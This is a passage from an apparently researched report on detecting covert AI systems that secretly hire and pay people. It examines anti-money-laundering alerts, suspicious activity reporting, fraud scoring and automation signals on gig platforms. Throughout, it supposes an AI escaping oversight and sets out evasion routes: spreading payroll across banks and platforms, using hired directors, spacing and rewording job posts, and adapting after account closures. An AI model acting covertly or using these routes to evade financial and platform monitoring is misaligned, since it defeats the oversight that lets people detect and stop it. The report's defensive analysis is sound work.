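The most quoted figure is that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives. Furst credits it to a report by the accounting firm PwC in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's site. *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (Murphy, Robu and Steinert, 2020), a paper from the consultancy McKinsey, puts the share at more than 90% for most banks. It adds that nobody acts on 80% to 90% of the reports banks do file, so only one or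 two alerts in a hundred would lead to any action. *Swedish Financial Sector Struggles To Harness AI Amid Skills Shortage* (2025), from the consultancy Advisense, gives 85% to 95%. These firms sell remedies for false alarms, so they have a reason to repeat the number.

Regulators have not had a better estimate to offer. When FinCEN estimated the burden of reporting in 2020, it wrote that it would need information on how hard it is to determine "whether alerts represent true alerts" (quoted in Money Laundering News, *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden*).

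The 90% to 95% figure is probably about right as the share of alerts that don't end in a report, since the Bank Policy Institute's data imply 96%. But analysts can close alerts about guilty customers or file reports on innocent ones. Banks must also define false positives very differently, because only about a quarter of those in Liminal's survey put their rate above 40%, which would be impossible if they all counted the same thing and the true range were 90% to 95%.

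There is little sign of general improvement. The accounting firm EY (2018) found that the share of alerts that led to reports had not risen since 2014. After interviewing banks again in 2023 and 2024, EY (2024) concluded that effectiveness by the usual measure was not improving significantly.

Official data cover reports, which come one step after alerts. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the government's financial intelligence unit decides which of them are suspicious. In 2025 it received more than 3 million and declared 92,043 suspicious, about 3%, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026). Around half of the suspicious transactions concerned people the authorities were already investigating.

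The reason a firm filed a report also mattered in the Dutch figures. Firms filed 60% of the reports because a transaction crossed a fixed threshold, such as a card payment above €15,000, and 40% because someone suspected a crime. The suspicion-based reports supplied about 87% of the transactions that the unit declared suspicious, so by that measure they were roughly ten times as likely to be worth passing on. A threshold that flags every company paying 400 people would presumably perform like the other thresholds.

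German prosecutors' feedback gives a harsher measure. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* says they sent the German unit 41,743 responses in 2025. About 96% concerned discontinued cases, and only 1,669 related to judgments, penalty orders, other court decisions or indictments. The unit fairly objects that a discontinued laundering case can still help police investigate the underlying crime, so the 96% isn't a false-alarm rate either.

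Some monitoring does much better than this. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Over a month of live use with three analysts, 89% of its 302 alerts were correct, compared with 61% of 211 monthly alerts from the institution's existing rules. Even the existing rules were wrong far less than 95% of the time. EY found in its interviews that new detection methods worked best against clear, well-defined risks that had already appeared at the bank. A covert AI payer doesn't yet fit that description, though mules do. If a covert AI recruited mules, banks might close the mules' accounts but leave the AI's own account open.

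### Machine learning without examples

Machine-learning detectors can greatly reduce false alarms, but usually by missing more of their targets. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested several methods on about 1.43 million transactions from SAML-D, a public dataset of simulated bank transfers, of which 1,697 were laundering. The methods included simple rules, which flagged very large payments and transfers between banks in different countries, and LightGBM, a widely used model built from decision trees.

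| Method | Alerts | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | about 150,000 | 525 | 0.35% | 31% |
| LightGBM | 72 | 64 | 89% | 4% |
| Several models combined | 65 | 59 | 91% | 3% |

LightGBM wrongly flagged only 8 innocent transactions, or about one in 180,000. That is better than the one in 139,000 that the earlier example needed for 10% precision. But it missed 1,633 of the 1,697 laundering transactions. Laundering was also more than 1,000 times as common in this dataset as covert AI payers were in the example. With the same error rates on 10 million accounts, LightGBM would raise about 56 false alerts and would probably catch none of the 10 covert payers. (Transactions and accounts are different units, so this is only a rough comparison.)

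*GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tested a method for detecting smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into small transfers through many accounts. On simulated data, about 70% of the accounts flagged by its best models were really laundering money, compared with fewer than half of those flagged by two older methods. The method did less well on a pattern that used existing money mules.

Results from real banks tend to be more modest. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, cites a test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases. That would save any compliance department a lot of work, but in the example, halving the false alerts would still leave about 5,000 of them, and about one alert in 625 would be correct.

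Researchers use simulated data because banks can't publish their customers' payments, and because whoever builds a simulation knows exactly which transactions are laundering. But a detector trained on that data learns the builder's idea of laundering. *AMLNet* (2025) compared its simulated laundering with the patterns that Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, would expect. Unusual transaction volumes made up 84.9% of the suspicious transactions, against an expected 10% to 60%. Integration, the stage at which laundered money re-enters the economy looking legitimate, made up 3.1%, against an expected 5% to 20%. The simulation therefore had too much of a conspicuous pattern and too little integration, which is harder to notice and closer to what a covert AI running an orderly payroll would produce.

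In real data, by contrast, the transactions are genuine but the labels are doubtful. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a guide based on its members' experience, lists the labels that banks train on, such as whether an analyst escalated a case, whether the bank filed a report and whether it dropped the customer. According to the guide, none of these is a gold standard. A model trained on them learns to repeat analysts' past suspicions and oversights.

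The association also explains why banks can't measure recall directly once a system is running. They know which alerts were worth investigating, but not what they missed. One remedy is to investigate a sample of accounts that scored too low to trigger an alert, which could work for common crimes. But in the example, the two missed payers are among almost 10 million unflagged accounts. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in 5,000 chance of including either of them, and the reviewer would then have to recognise the payer.

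No labelled examples of covert AI payers are known to exist for training, so nobody can estimate the 80% and 0.1% that the example assumed. Banks could still use models that flag unusual behaviour, but the Dutch Banking Association warns that these generally produce more false positives and that unusual behaviour is often innocent.

Companies such as Andon Labs could supply payment records from AI systems authorised to pay people. But a detector trained on those records would flag authorised payers along with covert ones. Suppose AI systems hired and paid people from 1% of the 10 million accounts with the owners' approval. A perfect detector of AI payers would flag about 100,000 accounts to find the 10 covert ones. Its precision for covert payers would be about one in 10,000, lower than that of the mediocre detector in the example, and would fall further as more businesses adopted the technology.

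### Does hiring more people give the payer away?

A good counterargument is that a covert AI that hires hundreds of people has to avoid raising suspicion with all of them and their banks, since the defender needs only one of them to raise the alarm. If each of n workers independently has a chance p of prompting a useful report, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, the chance would be about 33% for the company payer's 400 contractors and about 86% for the stablecoin payer's 2,000 workers.

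Nobody has measured p, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance per worker | 400 workers | 2,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% | almost 100% |

Alarming work probably raises p. A courier collecting a package of lab equipment from a car park is more likely to call someone than a person who answers customer emails. The argument is weakest when the payer needs only one errand, since a single worker with a p of 0.1% gives only a 0.1% chance of a report.

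The calculation also assumes that the workers' reports are independent, and they probably aren't. People who work for the same payer read the same advert and hear the same cover story, so if the story convinces one of them, it will probably convince most of the others. Suppose nine covert payers in ten have a story that no worker ever reports, while each worker hired by the tenth has a 1% chance of reporting it. The average is still 0.1% per worker. But the chance that a randomly chosen payer prompts a report is now about 10% with 400 workers, and it stays at about 10% with 2,000, because hiring more people exposes only the payers with bad stories.

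Banks' reports are not independent either. FIU-the Netherlands gives the example of a fraud with 100 payments, which one bank might report once and another might report 100 times. Reports from Dutch leasing firms rose from 87 to 389 in a year, mainly because one firm reported each transaction in a large fraud separately. Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023 and more than 420,000 in 2024, after their supervisor told them to report all forms of fraud, including old cases. A few decisions can therefore produce thousands of reports, or none. This dependence could sometimes help the defender, because a warning about AI payers might make many banks more alert at once.

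Even if someone reports the payer, someone else has to notice what the report means. With 2,000 workers and a 0.1% chance each, the expected number of reports is two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026), FinCEN received almost 28 million filings in the 2024 financial year, including routine reports of large cash transactions. Among these, one odd report about one worker's $100 would be easy to overlook. If investigators needed two reports to see a connection, the chance of getting enough reports would fall from 33% to 6% for the company payer and from 86% to 59% for the stablecoin payer, still assuming independence.

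Connecting reports is hard even when there are many of them. Germany's "Operation Chargeback" uncovered a card fraud that affected more than 4.3 million cardholders in 193 countries and cost over €300 million. PayTechLaw points out that the scheme ran for years despite several hundred suspicious activity reports, and that the annual report of Germany's financial intelligence unit doesn't explain why.

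Reports are easier to connect when they share a name. If the company payer sent its own transfers, every contractor's bank would see the same company, and a search for that company would find the banks' reports. Reports about the platform payer would instead name the platform, which has thousands of other customers.

Honest employers are also more likely to be reported as they grow. If each worker had a 0.01% chance of prompting a mistaken report, about 4% of honest employers with 400 workers would be reported. Ten thousand such employers would produce nearly 400 false leads, compared with about three correct leads from 10 covert payers of the same size.

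False alarms don't have to grow with activity in this way if software does the detecting. *TRACK* (2026) tested models that treat an account as a collection of transactions, and checked whether false alerts increased as innocent accounts gained more ordinary activity. Models that picked out the most telling transactions kept a low false-positive rate as activity grew. The rate could shift substantially for models that averaged over all transactions, and averaging could also dilute a few suspicious payments among many normal ones. The first approach would suit detecting a payer that hides a few strange errands in a large payroll, provided that the model had learned to recognize such errands.

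A worker's report might be most useful as a lead that shows the bank where to look. Murphy and colleagues found that units working from outside leads, such as police requests and news stories, reported productive results more than 80% of the time, while fewer than 2% of alerts without a lead were productive. Bayes' rule explains much of the difference, because a lead raises the base rate among the accounts the bank examines. Suppose workers' tips narrowed the search to a group of accounts in which 1% belonged to covert AI payers. About 89% of the detector's alerts within that group would be correct, compared with one in 1,250 across all businesses. This would still require the detector to be as accurate as the example assumed and the tips to identify accounts that a bank could find.

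## What happens after an alert: suspicious activity reports

Several bank employees would have to review an alert on the company payer's account before the bank reported it to anyone outside. An analyst who can't explain the payments usually passes the alert to an investigator, who reads the account's history, looks up the company and its director, and may ask the company what the payments are for. The investigator or a more senior colleague then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. At large US banks, only about one alert in 25 leads to a report.

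If the bank decides not to file, it may keep little record of the case. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators said that banks have no explicit duty to document such a decision, and that a concise statement is generally enough if they do (Orrick, *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements*, 2025). An analyst who looked at the company payer a year later might find only a line reading "outsourced call centre, contracts seen".

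### When a US bank must report

One part of the legal test for suspicion, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers attempts to disguise who controls money derived from illegal activities. A covert AI behind a hired director would be disguising its control, but if it had earned the money legally, that wouldn't meet this part of the test.

The reporting threshold is $5,000 for banks and, according to eCFR, $2,000 for money services businesses, which include money transmitters and many cryptocurrency exchanges. Firms may voluntarily report smaller amounts. The company payer passes the bank threshold with its second $3,000 transfer, and a payroll firm licensed as a money transmitter could have to report a single contractor's wages. A worker's bank would need to see 200 of the platform payer's $25 errand payments to reach $5,000. An exchange would need to link 20 of the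 stablecoin payer's $100 payments to reach $2,000.

The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. According to FFIEC's manual, this period doesn't start when software raises the alert, because the bank needs time to review it. If the matter needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. The bank can take another 30 days to file if it has no suspect. This extension probably wouldn't apply to the company payer, because the bank would name the company, and perhaps its director, as the suspect without realising that neither had chosen whom to pay.

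Bank staff can't tell a customer about a report, but they can discuss the facts behind it. In September 2026, regulators issued a joint statement encouraging banks to be less nervous about doing so. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of funds, and may say that it has restricted or closed an account because of suspected fraud. This is sensible for human customers, many of whom are victims, but a capable AI payer could work out from the questions that the bank was suspicious and move its money elsewhere.

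The United Kingdom gives its authorities more opportunity to stop a payment before it is made. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, and it risks committing an offence if it pays without it. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally holds the payment for up to 31 more days, which a court can extend. Banks may make small payments without asking, so the system is better suited to stopping one large transfer than hundreds of small wage payments. It also applies only when the bank suspects a crime, and a legitimate payroll wouldn't raise that suspicion.

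### The company payer on a timeline

Suppose the company payer pays its 400 contractors every 30 days, the first payroll triggers an alert, and the bank takes a month to find grounds for suspicion. The month is a guess, but the later dates follow the US filing rules.

| Day | What happens | Wages paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First payroll; software raises an alert | $1.2 million |
| 30 | Second payroll; investigator finds grounds for suspicion | $2.4 million |
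| 60 | Third payroll; the report is due | $3.6 million |
| 150 | Sixth payroll; the period for a follow-up report ends | $7.2 million |
| 180 | Seventh payroll; the follow-up report is due | $8.4 million |

A bank that met every deadline would have let the payer buy three months of work from 400 people by day 60, or 100 person-years of labour. If the AI had hired them for a three-month project, they would have finished it by then.

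The follow-up report on day 180 is also uncertain, because the timetable of 90 days plus 30 comes from FinCEN guidance that banks may choose to follow. The Federal Reserve, which issued the October 2025 explanation jointly with FinCEN, allows banks to rely on their ordinary risk-based monitoring instead. Banks don't have to review an account manually after filing to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. If the bank's software had by then learned to treat 400 monthly payments as normal for this customer, the bank might not file a second report.

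The report goes into FinCEN's database, and the government has no deadline for reviewing it. Someone may read it the next day, three years later or never.

### Who reads the reports

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, of which banks and credit unions filed a little over half. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the difference probably comes from how the reports were counted.

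The government uses the database heavily. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in the year, about 13 for every suspicious activity report filed. Some 464 agencies can use its search tool, but 96% of the searches came from a few federal partners that have connected the data to their own systems. But a search doesn't necessarily mean that someone read a report, and investigators often search for a name they already have.

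The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, reports that its staff searched Bank Secrecy Act filings in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with one. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report, and most of the rest with a report of a large cash transaction. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that has criticised the reporting system, estimates that the IRS carried out about 2,631 investigations in 2025. On that estimate, around 275 started from a suspicious activity report, or about one for every 17,000 filed. This ratio understates how useful the reports are, because other agencies also open cases from them and one case can draw on many reports. But they seem to be much more useful for investigating existing suspects than for finding new ones.

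FinCEN's own survey is more encouraging. Of about 1,400 users who responded, 86% said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. People who find the database useful are presumably also more willing to answer questions about it.

Official auditors have struggled to measure more precisely how much the reports are used. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement gave FinCEN limited data on how agencies used the reports or what impact they had (ABA Banking Journal, *Government watchdog*, 2022). An earlier audit had concluded that agencies could do much more with the reports (regreport.info, *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds*, 2020). The best-known hard figure is for cash reports, about 5.4% of which law enforcement accessed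 through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023 (regreport.info, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024). Cash reports are routine and require no suspicion, so the share of suspicious activity reports accessed is probably higher.

An investigator who already suspected the paying company or its director would find the bank's report in seconds. If nobody was under suspicion, the best hope of someone noticing the report might be the teams in many federal districts that read new local reports to find cases. They would have to decide that an odd payroll with no victim deserved more attention than reports of fraud and drug money.

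### Would the report mention an AI?

The standard US form has boxes for types of suspicious activity, a short field for a note to FinCEN, and space for a free-text account of what happened. It has no box for payments that software decided on. An analyst could report this in the free text, but little in the bank's records would suggest it. The analyst would more likely describe 400 transfers in round amounts to people with no clear connection to the company, and tick a box for payments with no apparent business or lawful purpose.

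Investigators might then misread the report as being about something else, such as human smuggling. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling between 2023 and 2025. Money services businesses filed about 97% of them, and in 59% of their reports they cited an unverifiable relationship between sender and recipient as a reason for filing, according to Orrick (2026). An AI that pays strangers would produce many such relationships. A smuggling investigator would look for migration routes and cash near the border, find neither, and probably close the file.

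No US agency appears to have the job of looking for AI payers in financial reports. FBI cybercrime investigators might be best placed to do it, because they could trace the internet addresses used to log in to the account to rented servers. The AI's developer might recognise its own system faster than investigators would, but private companies can't search the database of reports, and officials may disclose a report only as part of their duties under the Bank Secrecy Act. An investigator could still ask the developer about a server or a customer without mentioning that a bank had filed a report.

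### What a keyword would change

FinCEN could deal with this sorting problem by issuing an advisory and a keyword, as it did for unauthorised employment in June 2026. It did the same for deepfakes in November 2024, in an alert about criminals using AI-generated images and documents to get past identity checks. A bank that caught an AI payer opening an account with a fake passport might well use the deepfake keyword, which would send the report to people looking for fraudsters.

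If suspicious activity reports had a keyword for AI payers and banks used it 300 times in a year, one person at FinCEN could read all 300 reports. The advisory could also list questions for analysts to ask, such as which human approved a particular payment and whether the bank could speak to that person about it.

If banks reported every customer whose software chose its contractors, covert AI payers would be hard to find among the authorised ones. Cannabis offers a precedent. It is legal in many US states but illegal under federal law, so FinCEN has banks file labelled reports on cannabis businesses. About 80% of these reports are labelled "marijuana limited", which means the bank is only noting what kind of business the customer runs, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Another 13% are "marijuana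 termination" reports, filed when a bank ends the relationship. The cannabis labels also suggest a remedy, which is for FinCEN to ask banks to use its AI keyword only when they can't find a responsible human, and to leave out customers like Andon Labs.

Someone would also have to read the tagged reports as they arrived. FinCEN's published studies of particular crimes tend to cover years of past reports. Its September 2026 analysis of cryptocurrency investment scams covered 33,904 reports, the oldest filed three years earlier. Banks could learn from such a study how to recognize AI payers, but it would come far too late to catch the first ones.

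### How banks and police can connect reports

US law gives firms and police two ways to combine information from different banks, both named after sections of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Under section 314(b), registered firms may share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. They can also file a joint report. Suppose the company payer paid 100 contractors through each of four banks. Each bank would see a mid-sized employer. If the banks shared information, they might find that all four accounts had the same director, the same invoices with different letterheads, or a combined payroll far larger than any bank had been told about.

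Firms use 314(b) sharing more than they did, but still rarely. More than 65,480 reports mentioned it in the 2025 financial year, up from 48,223 in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. These made up about 1.4% of all reports in 2025. About 1,690 firms filed such reports in 2024, and that number hardly changed in 2025. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank has to know which other bank to call.

Under Section 314(a), law enforcement agencies can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to banks across the country, which search their records for matching accounts and transactions. In the 2025 financial year, FinCEN handled 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, involving 13,887 firms, and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. This is probably the most powerful tool against a payer with several accounts, because a single request could find accounts that no bank knew were related.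 But the agency needs credible evidence of laundering or terrorism, as well as a name. If an AI hired a different director for each company, investigators would have to discover each name separately.

### Closing, freezing and seizing

Banks most often respond to a suspicious customer by closing the account, which they can do without proving anything. This is a weak response to an AI payer. If one of the four banks closed the AI's account, 100 contractors might be paid late, but the AI would keep its money and move the wages to the other three banks. It would also learn something about what makes banks suspicious, as a human criminal would, but an AI running many companies could apply the lesson to all of them within minutes.

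Freezing money works better, especially when a victim reports the theft quickly. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims recover money that cybercriminals have sent abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds through the program. Foreign partners froze half of it, and $95.5 million went back to victims. About half of the frozen money came from email fraud against businesses, the source of income that METR discussed for escaped AI agents. Some stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens. An AI that stole the money for its wages could therefore lose a good part of it before paying anyone, but if it earned the money, there would be no victim to report it.

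Seizure takes the money permanently, but prosecutors normally have to convince a court that the money is connected to a crime. Seizure also reaches only the accounts that investigators have found. If the payer held equal sums at four banks and police knew about only one, a seizure would leave the payer with three-quarters of its money and reveal that police were looking for it.

Police can instead ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so that they can watch it, though the bank doesn't have to agree. This may be the most useful response to a payer with several accounts, because police could trace where the money comes from and which other companies send or receive it. If they could find every account first, they could freeze them all on the same day, which would give the AI much less chance to adapt. The drawback is that the work continues while they watch. Police can usually guess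 what a human gang's money is for, but they might not know whether an AI's next $3,000 would buy a month of customer service or something dangerous.

### The proposal to judge banks by results

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed to rewrite the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, replacing a withdrawn 2024 proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to "measure success by the volume of paperwork", according to FinCEN. The rule would match scrutiny more closely to risk and separate a bank's duty to design a reasonable programme from its duty to carry it out. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) explains that supervisors would generally act only on "significant or systemic" failures to carry out the programme. Examiners could not replace a bank's reasonable judgment of risk with their own.

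Comments closed on June 9. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, published a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals in late October.

The change could let a bank assign analysts to study AI payers without worrying that an examiner would criticise it for filing fewer routine reports. The bank could also use more AI of its own. Representative French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, and a Republican colleague urged FinCEN to let banks use AI throughout their programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). Software that could read 400 contracts and check whether the company's clients existed would make false alarms much cheaper to investigate, which is the most important requirement for a detector with a very rare target.

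But banks would focus on the risks they already know about. The company payer looks like a low-risk employer, so it would get less attention. Banks would also have to build the government's list of national priorities into their risk assessments. The first list, from June 2021, includes fraud and cybercrime but not AI systems that hire people. If a bank missed a single covert AI payer, its supervisor would probably consider that an isolated failure, however much harm the AI did.

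The proposal would therefore probably hurt detection until the government described the threat, and help afterwards. Without an advisory, a bank is most likely to report an AI payer by accident, because an analyst found a payroll slightly odd and filed a report to be safe. The Treasury wants fewer of these cautious, low-value reports. With an advisory and a place on the priorities list, a bank would have a reason to look for AI payers and the staff to do it.

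Strict rules don't guarantee reports either. In October 2026 Bank of America admitted that it had wilfully failed to file suspicious activity reports, and FinCEN fined it $1.2 billion, according to *FinCEN Hits Bank of America With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over AML Failures* (2026). The failures involved Chinese money laundering networks and illicit finance along the southwest border, both of which FinCEN had repeatedly warned about. In December, Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and two other bodies had found the United States falling short. Their assessors visited in March (FATF, 2026), so they judged the system that the proposal would loosen.

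## Checks by gig platforms and payment processors

A gig platform usually knows what a payment was for, while a bank has to guess. Platforms and payment processors can also act much sooner than banks. A processor can refuse a card payment in under a second, whereas a US bank has at least 30 days to report a suspicious one.

Gig platforms and payment processors built their checks to stop theft and scams. They have little reason to flag a payer that spends its own money, pays on time and asks for lawful errands, whether it is a person or an AI.

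### What the platform and the processor can see

The job text is the most useful record because only it describes what the payer wants done. The other records mostly help to show whether software is doing the hiring. Messages might show that a payer answers within seconds at four in the morning. Posting times show whether jobs arrive singly or in batches. Login records include the device and internet address, so a platform might notice that a customer that calls itself a small marketing firm always connects from a rented server.

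The processor can recognise the same card or device at every business it serves. It also learns about disputes, in which a cardholder asks their bank to reverse a payment, and it may handle the payouts to workers.

None of these records shows whether anybody gave the AI permission. An agent doing authorized work for a market research firm would also reply at night, post in batches and connect from a server.

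### How a payment gets its fraud score

Stripe runs the checkout page for standard RentAHuman accounts and has a fraud-detection tool called Radar. The steps below follow Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*, with details from its technical documentation.

1. The software collects data about the payment, the customer and the device. Stripe gathers device details and internet addresses automatically, and advises businesses to ask for the cardholder's name, billing address and security code. A script on the page can also record how the customer behaves. According to Stripe's *Advanced fraud detection*, bots tend to move through a checkout form much faster than people do, and a pasted card number is another warning sign.
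2. It compares each item with patterns from past legitimate and fraudulent payments.
3. It gives clear warning signs, such as a location mismatch, more weight than minor irregularities.
4. A model combines the results into a single score.

Radar's risk score runs from 0 to 99, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. By default, 65 to 74 means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments unless the business changes the setting. It allows elevated-risk payments, though on some plans the business can have a person review them.

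The model learns to recognize fraud partly from payments that businesses mark as fraudulent when refunding them. Marking a payment this way also adds the customer's email address and card to a block list. If nobody complains about an AI payer, its payments will enter the training data as legitimate, and the model will probably become less likely to flag similar customers.

Stripe's *Updates to Radar pricing (January 2027)* says Stripe blocked $110 billion in fraud in the previous year and helped platforms block more than 3 million fraudulent accounts. Its page on advanced fraud detection gives a much smaller figure, more than $500 million a month, or about $6 billion a year. The larger figure may count every blocked attempt, including repeated attempts with the same card. Neither figure would include an AI payer that used its own money.

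Radar's newer features also target people who cheat businesses, such as customers who open many accounts to reuse free trials, customers who run up a bill and never pay it, and fraudulent merchants (Bakouch, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*). In 2026 Stripe extended Radar from cards and some bank debits to every payment method it supports, including stablecoins (Stripe, *Updates to Radar for LPMs and Billing coverage and pricing (October 2026)*).

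### When software is a normal customer

Until recently, a customer that filled in a form in two seconds without moving a mouse was probably a fraudster's bot, but it may now be an AI agent shopping for someone. Sadanani writes in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that signals such as mouse movements and browser details "vanish" when an agent is buying. Stripe relies instead on the history of the customer and the payment method, which it has often seen at other businesses.

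Checking a card's history is a sensible way to catch stolen cards. Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage* gives two examples of the risk signals Stripe shares about agents' payments: the likelihood that the card is stolen, and the likelihood of card testing, in which criminals make payments to find out which stolen numbers work. But an AI payer using a card with five clean years would seem less risky because of that history, even if the cardholder had no idea what the AI was buying.

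Sadanani reports fraud rates near zero since large retailers began selling through agents on Stripe's system. But a purchase that an agent paid for without permission would count as fraud only if someone noticed and complained.

Stripe also gives payments on its checkout page a bot score, which estimates the likelihood that a malicious bot made them. Bakouch contrasts such bots with agents that customers have authorised. Bakouch's examples of malice are buying up scarce stock, abusing promotional prices and getting round purchase limits, and a covert AI that paid the full price for an errand would do none of these.

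### What freelance sites look for

Freelance sites check job posts and accounts as well as payments. *Building the World's Most Trusted Work Marketplace* (Kelly, 2025) describes how Upwork scores risk in real time and trains models to remove illegitimate job posts within seconds, before any freelancer sees them. Kelly, who runs Upwork's trust and safety work, says contact between legitimate users and bad actors fell by more than 80% in two years. The article doesn't report how many honest clients the models stopped.

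Upwork (2022) published some of the warning signs, telling freelancers to be wary of clients with many open jobs and no money spent, few or poor reviews, or an unverified payment method. An honest AI payer would show the opposite signs. After six months, the platform payer would have spent $90,000 and probably have hundreds of good reviews, so a cautious freelancer would prefer it to most new human clients.

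Identity checks could be a greater obstacle. Upwork's *Recognize red flags and avoid scams* explains that the company asks clients and freelancers to verify their identity, sometimes with government documents. A covert AI would need a false identity or a willing person, as it would to open a company bank account. RentAHuman, by contrast, asks an agent only for a name and an email address.

Some sites may be harder for new payers to join. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, according to its *Acceptable Use Policy*. An AI could still use it through an existing customer's account.

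### Running the platform payer through the checks

The platform payer opens one account, pays by card and buys about 20 errands a day at $25 each.

| Stage | What the firms check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Whether the same device, internet address or email domain has a record of abuse | Passes with one new account |
| First payment | Stolen card, mismatched details, bot-like behaviour | Most likely point of failure |
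| Later payments | The card's history, refunds and disputes | Easier with each undisputed payment |
| Job posts | Scams and unlawful tasks | Passes if each errand looks lawful |
| Payouts | Whether the accounts receiving money look fraudulent | Examines the workers, not the payer |

The first payment is risky because the customer is new, may connect from a rented server and may fill in the form like a bot. Radar would let through a payment with a risk score of 68 but would by default block one that scored 80, and the AI would then need another card or way to pay. Twenty small charges a day might also look odd, but the AI could combine similar errands into one job with 20 places and pay once.

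Fraud checks are most likely to expose a covert AI when it uses its operator's card without permission. The operator can dispute the charges, and the processor will then treat the payments as fraud without needing to know that an AI made them. An operator who gets a phone alert for every charge might stop the AI on the first day, while one who reads a monthly statement might not notice until it has paid for 600 errands. If the card belongs to someone the AI paid to open an account, that person has no reason to dispute the charges.

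A payer could try to hide the pattern by splitting the work among ten accounts, each buying two errands a day, but the firms have worked hard on detecting linked accounts. Stripe links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to multi-account abuse, according to Bakouch, and compares device fingerprints, internet addresses and email domains to find it. Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* bans multiple accounts for several purposes, including evading a suspension. Detection is becoming harder because generative AI has removed old giveaways such as gibberish email addresses and inconsistent names, according to a speaker in Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, who describes one user with 86,000 accounts.

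The payer might do better with one account on each of several platforms, which wouldn't break rules against duplicate accounts. No single platform would then have all the job descriptions. A processor serving several of the platforms could still recognise the card, but the payments would look like those of a customer who hires a lot of freelancers.

### Signs of automation in 303 job posts

Mehta and Deshkumar provide the most direct evidence of what a platform could detect. On February 20, 2026, about two weeks after RentAHuman's launch, they downloaded the 303 publicly visible job posts. Each poster's ID began with a prefix showing how the post had reached the site. People using the website had posted 204 jobs. Another 52 came through the API, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Posts from the last two channels, which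 the researchers call programmatic, made up 32.7% of the total.

They treat 32.7% as a lower bound on automated posting, because a program can also operate the website through a browser. The share of hiring done by AI could be lower, since a person can write a simple script that posts jobs through the API or approve each post an agent drafts.

Each post also had a field for the type of poster. It was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 from the programmatic channels, so workers could not use it to identify posts from those channels. The platform had better information because its server assigned the ID prefixes.

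Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three further signs of automation:

- **Burst timing.** In the programmatic channels, 42% of consecutive posts arrived less than a minute apart, compared with 17% on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three different display names.
- **Template reuse.** Software that compared job titles found 55 groups of near-duplicates across the whole dataset.
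- **Callback addresses.** Some posts told workers to send results to a web address where a program could collect them. One group included an address that a computer uses only to refer to itself.

The gaps between posts are weaker evidence than they appear because the researchers measured them across everyone using a channel. Programmatic posters were especially active in the first three days, so some short gaps may come from different posters arriving at once. The 28-second median for a single account is stronger evidence, though a person could prepare 20 jobs in a spreadsheet and upload them together.

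The self-referring address is good evidence of automation, but it was a mistake, because a worker who opened it would have reached their own computer rather than the poster's. A more careful AI would use a working address or collect results through the platform. It could also easily wait 40 minutes between jobs and rewrite each title. The three signs would therefore mostly detect careless software, and much of that software would be working for people who had approved it.

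### What counted as abuse

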